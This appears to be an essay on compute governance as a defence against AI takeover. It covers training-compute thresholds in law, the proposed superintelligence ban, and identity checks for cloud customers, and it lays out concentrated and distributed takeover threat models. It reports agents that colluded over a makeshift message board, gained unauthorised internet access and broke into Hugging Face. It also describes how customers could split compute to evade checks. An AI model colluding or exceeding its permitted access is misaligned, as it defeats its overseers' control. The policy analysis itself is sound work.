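# Compute governance against AI takeover by one dominant system or by many

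## What compute is, and two ways AI systems could take over

Compute governance means steering AI through the hardware it runs on. A government or a company can count AI chips, decide who gets them, or restrict what their owners do with them. It appeals to people who fear that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, because the most capable systems depend on huge numbers of specialised chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power. Critics worry that this dependence also gives whoever controls the chips power over everyone who needs them.

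Whether such controls would help depends on how AI systems might take over. One system could come to dominate, or people could cede control to many systems, none of which rules the rest. The two outcomes require different amounts of compute, held by different actors, so a rule that guards well against one can have no effect on the other.

### Chips, training and inference

"Compute" means computing power, and also the chips that supply it. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors originally developed for graphics, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and connect them so they can work on the same job. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. The computation itself is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which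 is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

Training creates a model. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of data, sometimes for three months or more, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to carry out a long task. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run a copy. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download that file.

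Popular products need many copies of a model, so inference uses a lot of compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI also found that at three companies, the final training runs that produce released models take only a small share of research and development spending. Experiments account for much of the rest.

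### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

More training compute has reliably produced better models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in about thirteen years. Data, algorithms and skilled people matter too, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute stands out as a place to intervene because four properties make it governable.

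Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Finally, compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, which they cannot do with talent.

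Finally, compute comes from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, but other companies are now major chip designers too. Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

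Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. They see three uses for compute in governing AI. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI, which governments could learn by having cloud companies report very large jobs. Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what purpose. For example, a government might subsidise safety research, or hold chips in reserve to slow the overall pace of AI progress. Enforcement means being able to act when somebody breaks a rule, by cutting off access or by selling only chips that cannot be linked in large numbers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these measures could threaten privacy and centralise power, and they propose guardrails.

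These properties hold for big clusters and weaken as clusters get smaller. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models it runs, and single copies of a model are very hard to find. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that any given capability requires. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from a small number of actors whom governments can watch. That offers some reassurance about the leading actors, but much less about the growing number behind them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that existing policies tend to assume the technical means of control without demonstrating that they work.

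### Concentrated takeover

In a concentrated takeover, one AI system, or one set of copies acting together, gains decisive power over humanity. The end state is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be benign, and it could end arms races that no collection of rivals can end. But if it is bad, there are no other societies to overtake it or take in its refugees.

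The usual story begins with one project somewhat ahead of the others, whose AI systems become good enough at AI research to do most of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce that builds still better systems. It estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI with no more than broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

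Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Each advance makes the next one harder to find but also enlarges the workforce looking for it. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the added difficulty and progress accelerates; if *r* is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the data behind them are thin. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

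Compute is one possible bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The answer was fairly easily in the baseline model, but not easily in a version built around frontier-scale experiments. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, limiting a project's chips limits its self-improvement. If not, the project might keep improving its AI on the chips it already has, and a rule that only stopped it from buying more would come too late.

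The last step is from a large lead to a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain. Bostrom takes the possibility seriously because he thinks an agency with a big enough technological lead can use that lead to stop anyone else from catching up.

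Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, made that thought more exact. Suppose two power-seeking AI systems begin their development some time apart. The leader needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival (*AT*). The follower starts later, by a lag (*LT*), and then needs time to prepare a defence (*DT*). The leader ends up alone if

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

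If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, a follower with a lag of 15 days is ready on day 25 and survives. With a lag of 25 days, it is ready on day 35, five days too late. The model is not suited to forecasting, because in its simplest form it has only two players, who never bargain, and the leader attacks as soon as it can. It does show that a compute control that slows only the followers lengthens the lag and so makes a single winner more likely.

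In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on a later book by Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a lead would become decisive only if capability changed very fast, especially if the change surprised most of the world. If progress were slower, he thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing theirs. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe could produce such a fast change, which is why the arguments over *r* and over bottlenecks matter so much.

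Concentrated takeover requires one project to control enough compute to train a frontier model and then run a vast number of AI researchers. At the end of 2025, no lab had far more compute than the others. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. A system that had escaped its developer might later get chips elsewhere, but the early stages of a takeover would probably happen in large clusters, where compute is easiest to see.

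### Distributed takeover

Humans can also lose control to many AI systems, none of which rules the others. This is called a distributed takeover, and it can be sudden or gradual. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story of a gradual one. Companies adopt software that can manage staff and make deals, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than regulators can follow. Because they sell people cheap and plentiful goods, nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually, these firms use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines do not.

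Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the story, regardless of which company or system carries out each step. Aligning one system with its owner's wishes or shutting down one company does not remove that pressure, and neither do strict national rules. In one variant of the story, countries that tightly regulate the automated firms eventually loosen their rules or lose significance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human work, and that they might stop doing so if AI does the work instead. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose out to firms that delegate to AI, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Changes in one area reinforce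 changes in others, as when rich automated firms lobby for looser laws. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. This could happen without an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in capability.

An obvious objection is that an AI chief executive that faithfully served its shareholders could simply tell the board where things were heading. The best reply is that the board may already have given up regular check-ins to keep pace with its rivals, and could not bring them back without falling behind unless the rivals did the same. So the argument depends on companies not only competing but also failing to reach an agreement, and people do sometimes reach agreements. Another difficulty, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit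 and colleagues, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose ground. A limit on compute might interrupt that progress.

The sudden version involves collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists with conflict and miscoordination as a way groups of AI systems can fail. Chan and colleagues recount a small real case from 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A larger event of this sort could be either kind of takeover, whatever the number of agents. A thousand copies that pursue one plan count as one system. The takeover would be distributed if agents from rival developers worked together against people and none of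 them became dominant.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that competition among many systems would end with one dominant, because small differences between them would compound through more compute and self-improvement. It adds that even a lasting balance among them would go badly for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about having many systems. If each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be friendly and could bring people into a coalition that protects them. They concede that long wars between AI systems might kill humans as bystanders. Their argument also assumes that the danger comes from systems that seek power, so it does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people losing influence to systems that are merely cheaper and better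 at the work.

Distributed takeover depends on the total amount of compute. It requires enough chips for AI to do a large part of society's work, though many different owners may hold them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the compute in operation. Chip counts understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which by Epoch AI's figures grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

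### Power grabs, and three questions for any control

People might also use obedient AI to seize control for themselves. Such a power grab would need compute, as a concentrated takeover by AI would, and Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both, since it includes a human dictatorship without rivals. The remedies differ, because making AI systems reliably obedient protects against takeover by AI but helps a would-be dictator. Chan and colleagues distinguish the two dangers and warn that a badly designed control could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. This risk comes from the same properties that make compute governable. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that when a resource is easy to meter and to deny, a few owners will by default control access to it.

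It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether any control on compute makes concentrated takeover less likely, whether it makes distributed takeover less likely, and whether it leaves fewer actors able to build advanced AI.

A policy that guards against one kind of takeover can easily fail to address the other, or make it more likely. A cap on the size of any single training run could keep one project from pulling far ahead without limiting the millions of copies of existing models that firms might put in charge of their affairs. Spreading chips among many developers makes it harder for one system to gain a decisive lead, but it adds competitors, and competition puts those who keep human oversight at a disadvantage. Reserving chips for one supervised project would ease that competition, but it would leave everyone else further behind and concentrate a very large stock of chips in one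 place. A cap on the world's total compute would affect the risk of both kinds of takeover, if someone had the power to enforce it.

The number of capable actors is harder to score than the other two, because a smaller number lowers some risks and raises others. Five developers can reach an agreement more easily than fifty, and inspectors can watch them more closely. But with only five, there are fewer rivals to resist if one developer, or its AI, tries to take control.

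## Training compute thresholds in law

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted one. A threshold gives regulators a way to pick out the few models that might be dangerous from the thousands released, and developers can estimate training compute before a model exists. How much a threshold helps against a takeover depends on what the law requires of developers who cross it and on how capable models below it can be.

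### Estimating the compute in a training run

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* = 6*ND*.

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* counts only the active ones.

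Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. A model with a tenth as many active parameters, trained on the same data, would be just above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s working at 40% of its theoretical speed would need nearly five months to perform 10^26 operations. The estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need less than two days if they could all work on one job. So 10^26 operations is still far beyond a university or a small company, but no longer a large amount of compute for a leading developer.

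The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, which have grown. Suppose a model with 10^12 active parameters learns from 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has it write 6 × 10^12 tokens of practice answers, which adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. The total, 1.02 × 10^26, puts the model over a 10^26 threshold only if the regulator counts this later stage. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

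### The laws and what they require

The first threshold to take effect was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with the same threshold, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms.

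The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The total includes compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests similar capabilities. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

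California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). All these developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

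New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million test, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report an incident. The law exempts those reports from public records requests. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also has a law that starts in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states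 as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so it is hard to know how many models exceed these thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that no deployed model met the Executive Order's criteria in July 2024. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are now old. The law journal article reports that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half, so the leading developers have probably all crossed the higher threshold by now.

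### One dominant system

A project that might produce a dominant system would almost certainly cross these thresholds early. Its developer would know months in advance that the training run would exceed 10^26 FLOP. That gives a government a short list of companies to watch and named people to contact when something goes wrong.

However, these laws mostly require disclosure, and none of them limits how large a training run may be or how many chips a developer may use to improve its own AI. The EU comes closest to a limit, because the Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market. But a developer that uses a model internally to automate AI research might never put that model on the market.

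California's law does cover some of that internal work. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, by default every three months. Of all the provisions in these laws, this one probably bears most directly on concentrated takeover. But it still depends on the developer's own assessment, and three months could be a long time if AI research had begun to accelerate as Chan and colleagues describe.

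Incident reports arrive even later. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state's clause on actual loss of control covers events that cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a repeat would have to qualify for reporting under another clause, even though a government would want to hear about such a near miss.

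Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the Executive Order had an independent technical way to verify the figures. This matters less for the biggest projects. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. A developer close to the threshold would be much more tempted to report a false figure.

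Any slowdown from the duties would fall on the largest developers and slightly shorten the leader's lead over its rivals. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a shorter lead makes a single winner less likely. But no plausible lead depends on the weeks a few people spend writing reports.

### What stays below the line

A distributed takeover might not involve any model above the threshold. The law journal article cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers the first model with a dangerous capability but not the models that reach it with less compute a few years later.

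Developers can also build on models that others have trained. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and picks up much of its ability. The EU counts the compute used to generate those outputs, but this can be a small fraction of the compute used to train the large model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model also takes little compute. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but useful changes often take far fewer.

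Compute spent after training can also make a model more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it runs. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of such models working in parallel are less dangerous than one full-size model just because each took less compute to train.

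A model above the threshold carries the same legal duties whether its developer runs ten copies or ten million. Inference for a popular model can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did, and a training threshold counts none of it. These laws also require nothing of an ordinary company that hands its management over to a model it has licensed, which is where people lose control in Critch's story and in the account by Kulveit and colleagues. Thresholds would have some value in helping a government identify who made the models, but they would do very little to slow such handovers.

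### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Hooker thinks compute thresholds as governments have used them are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at which scale. The Executive Order set its threshold above every model then in use, which implied to her that the government was more concerned with unforeseen risks from future models than with auditing the harms of existing ones.

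Good evidence supports her point about prediction. As compute rises, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its practical abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying progress is gradual. They may be right, but this does not help a regulator much, because an attack on a power grid also either works or fails.

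Transformer defends a more modest role for compute thresholds, in which the law uses them to choose which models to test and imposes restrictions only on the basis of the results. Governments want to catch capabilities that no model has yet, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and those are most likely to appear first in the models with the most training compute. If a whole generation of models turns out to be harmless, the government can raise the threshold. On this view, there was nothing odd about a threshold that no existing model met.

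Alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Counting users works only after release, when it may be too late. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, nearly all on models that plainly pose no such risk. The law journal article similarly proposes using a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

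Hooker is right that nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, and Ball and Ramakrishnan found no support for that number in the research literature. But as a first filter for the largest projects, a threshold only needs to correlate roughly with risk, and it does. However, existing laws implement only part of what the threshold's defenders describe. California and New York require developers to publish their own safety plans, but neither state requires models above the threshold to pass government tests before release.

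The other weak point is how thresholds are updated. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but contains no formula for updating it automatically, and one group of researchers has already recommended raising it to 10^26. A higher threshold keeps the list of models short enough to examine properly, so a government worried about one dominant system should want that. A government worried about many systems should want a lower threshold that covers smaller models as dangerous capabilities spread to them, though the list would soon become too long to use.

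### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that do frontier research instead of using the model as the trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that a law could use spending on compute instead.

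They argue partly that training compute is getting harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a deployed model keeps learning, all the compute it uses might count as training. Lawmakers also have to decide how to treat a model trained with less compute than the threshold, but using a more efficient design discovered by a model above it. States might answer these questions differently, and a developer could plan its training around their answers. Legislators are more familiar with a company's annual spending, which also changes less from year to year.

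They also argue that much of the danger comes from a developer's conduct rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to guard an important algorithm from foreign spies, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a powerful model internally with others that are harmless on their own. Banks offer a precedent. A bank's conduct can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and American law regulates many banks according to their size. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not change in this way after it leaves the factory.

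A test based on a developer's spending seems better than a pure compute threshold for preventing takeover by one dominant system. The early stages of such a takeover would happen inside a developer, where research agents, security and internal deployment matter more than the size of the last training run. California and New York have moved partly in this direction by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. Revenue is a worse test than spending, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and face only the lighter duties.

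Entity-based regulation would do less to prevent distributed takeover. It would cover a large developer's small models, which a compute threshold misses, but not the many companies that fine-tune or run open-weight models on modest budgets, which Ball and Ramakrishnan intend to exempt. It would also miss a small team that found a far cheaper way to train a powerful model, until the team spent enough to be covered.

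### Sparing small developers, or keeping them small

Thresholds are designed to spare small developers. Transformer argues that abolishing them would entrench the largest companies, because only those companies could afford to test every model they made. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a threshold set at a high level of spending would also spare small developers, but they expect a fixed compute threshold to lose this advantage over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies far from the frontier can afford to use 10^26 FLOP.

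But a duty that begins at a threshold also gives companies a reason to stay under it. If, for illustration, the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.025% for one that takes in $20 billion. The smaller company might decide to keep its models just below the threshold, and the law would then have protected the leaders from a challenger. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies will adjust how they count compute to keep a model below the threshold, and that regulators will spend their time auditing training runs with no gain in safety.

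It is unknown whether any developer has held back for this reason. It seems unlikely under the present laws, since publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The two-tier design in California and New York also gives small companies less reason to hold back, because those that cross the compute threshold owe only the lighter duties. For now, these laws probably have little effect on the number of capable developers. A law that made developers wait for permission could have a larger effect.

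### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill combines a compute threshold with a list of forbidden capabilities and attaches much heavier consequences to both.

The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that this work would stop immediately and could not resume until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll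 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but crossing it leads to a risk assessment.

The ban itself does not depend on compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also prohibits any system that shows any of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison.

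Critics say this would outlaw models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also reports that the evaluator METR had found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. The critics seem to read the bill correctly. Whether this counts against the bill depends on whether one thinks, as the sponsors do, that the leading developers ought to stop. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

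Capability traits fill some of the gaps that a compute threshold leaves. They apply to small distilled models as well as huge ones, and to models that a company never releases. The trait about automated research directly covers the loop that could produce a dominant system, which no disclosure law does. But traits are much harder to measure than compute, especially during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. With prison as the penalty, that reason would be strong. A compute threshold still applies to developers who choose not to test.

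If it worked as written, the bill would do more than any existing threshold to prevent a concentrated takeover that began in the United States. It would also slow a distributed one, because new frontier models would stop arriving. Companies could still keep handing work to any system that stayed below the compute line and showed none of the six traits. Developers abroad could carry on until the United States secured the international agreements that the bill directs it to seek, and a long pause might only change which country had the leading project. The number of companies in the United States able to build advanced AI would depend on how many charters the new department granted.

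## Identity checks on cloud computing customers

The threshold laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has a record, because it needs to know how many chips the customer used, and for how long, to bill for them. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would use that record by requiring cloud companies to establish who is renting large amounts of compute and to tell the government about some of those customers.

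For decades, banks have had to check their customers' identities to guard against money laundering. The fullest proposal for applying such rules to AI is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023).

### Whom the provider checks

Egan and Heim would apply the full checks only to customers whose compute reaches a threshold. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and reviewing the figure regularly. A customer at that level would give the provider much the same information as it gives its bank, including proof of incorporation, its directors' names, and details of its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). It would also say in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The provider would check the identities against government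 registers and record each large sale or refusal.

The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. A customer might match it by being on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, or by having funding that nobody can trace. Requesting far more compute than today's leading models need might also count, and this ground is the most relevant to takeover. The government could then order the provider to suspend the customer. Egan and Heim see this as a big advantage of renting out compute over selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

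The provider would use only what it already knows from the order and the bill, such as the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are networked. It would not look at the customer's code, data or model. The scheme could work alongside "confidential computing", a service some providers sell that makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. But providers would find it hard to verify what customers say they are doing.

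### Adding up chip-hours

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, one chip rented for one hour. An H100 in a large training run performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

A customer using about 29,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would set off on days 50 and 80. It would lose access on day 100 if it had not passed the identity checks by then. The provider would usually know much sooner that the customer was going to reach the threshold, because customers have to book thousands of chips in advance and negotiate contracts of this size with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect few customers to be close to the threshold, because frontier developers use orders of magnitude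 more compute than almost everyone else.

A bill shows the total hours but not what they were used for. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run, so a customer might pass 10^26 FLOP while working on a model that the threshold laws do not cover. A company running a chatbot on 3,000 H100s would also reach 69 million chip-hours in a little over two and a half years, so a rule has to specify the period over which hours are counted.

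A bigger problem arises when a customer uses several providers. If it divides the 10^26 FLOP evenly among ten, each one bills for 6.9 million chip-hours, a tenth of the threshold, and none of them gets even the first warning. Three providers would be enough to avoid that warning. The government could lower the threshold tenfold, but that would put many more ordinary customers through the full checks, and a customer trying to avoid them could use more providers. Pooling the providers' records works better, because the customer's hours can then be added together.

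American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers tried to avoid these reports by splitting their money into smaller amounts, which Congress made a crime. Cloud customers could similarly split their computing among several companies. The companies could look for this by comparing records, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim want official guidance or a change in the law, and note that US authorities have already approved sharing information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

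That method finds a match only if the customer gives both providers the same identity. A customer that rents through several shell companies would go undetected unless the providers could trace those companies to one owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule due in January 2024, which required companies to disclose their owners, would help. The Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025, so providers would have to do more of the tracing themselves.

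### Telling training from other work

Providers might be able to tell what a customer is doing without reading its data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers were built on records from an MIT computing cluster and used signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how heavily the processor cores and memory were used.

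Nobody in that setting was trying to disguise a job. Researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise training as something else, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads its training over several providers. Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference, since a model that writes practice answers for its own training is running inference.

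Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, ten of whom are training models without having said so, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about each group. It would flag nine or ten of those ten, but also about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five out of six flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A flag would therefore be a good reason to question a customer, but not to cut it off. Egan and Heim want providers to use high-level signals as a prompt for further checks.

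### American rules, proposed and in force

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, so that foreign hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the concern to AI training. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist in cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

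Later measures have mostly served export controls. A January 2026 rule made possible licensed sales of some advanced chips to China. One condition is that the Chinese buyer screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips they are barred from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, does not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. By mid-November, the Senate had not passed it. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote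 Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A weaker House bill from June would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

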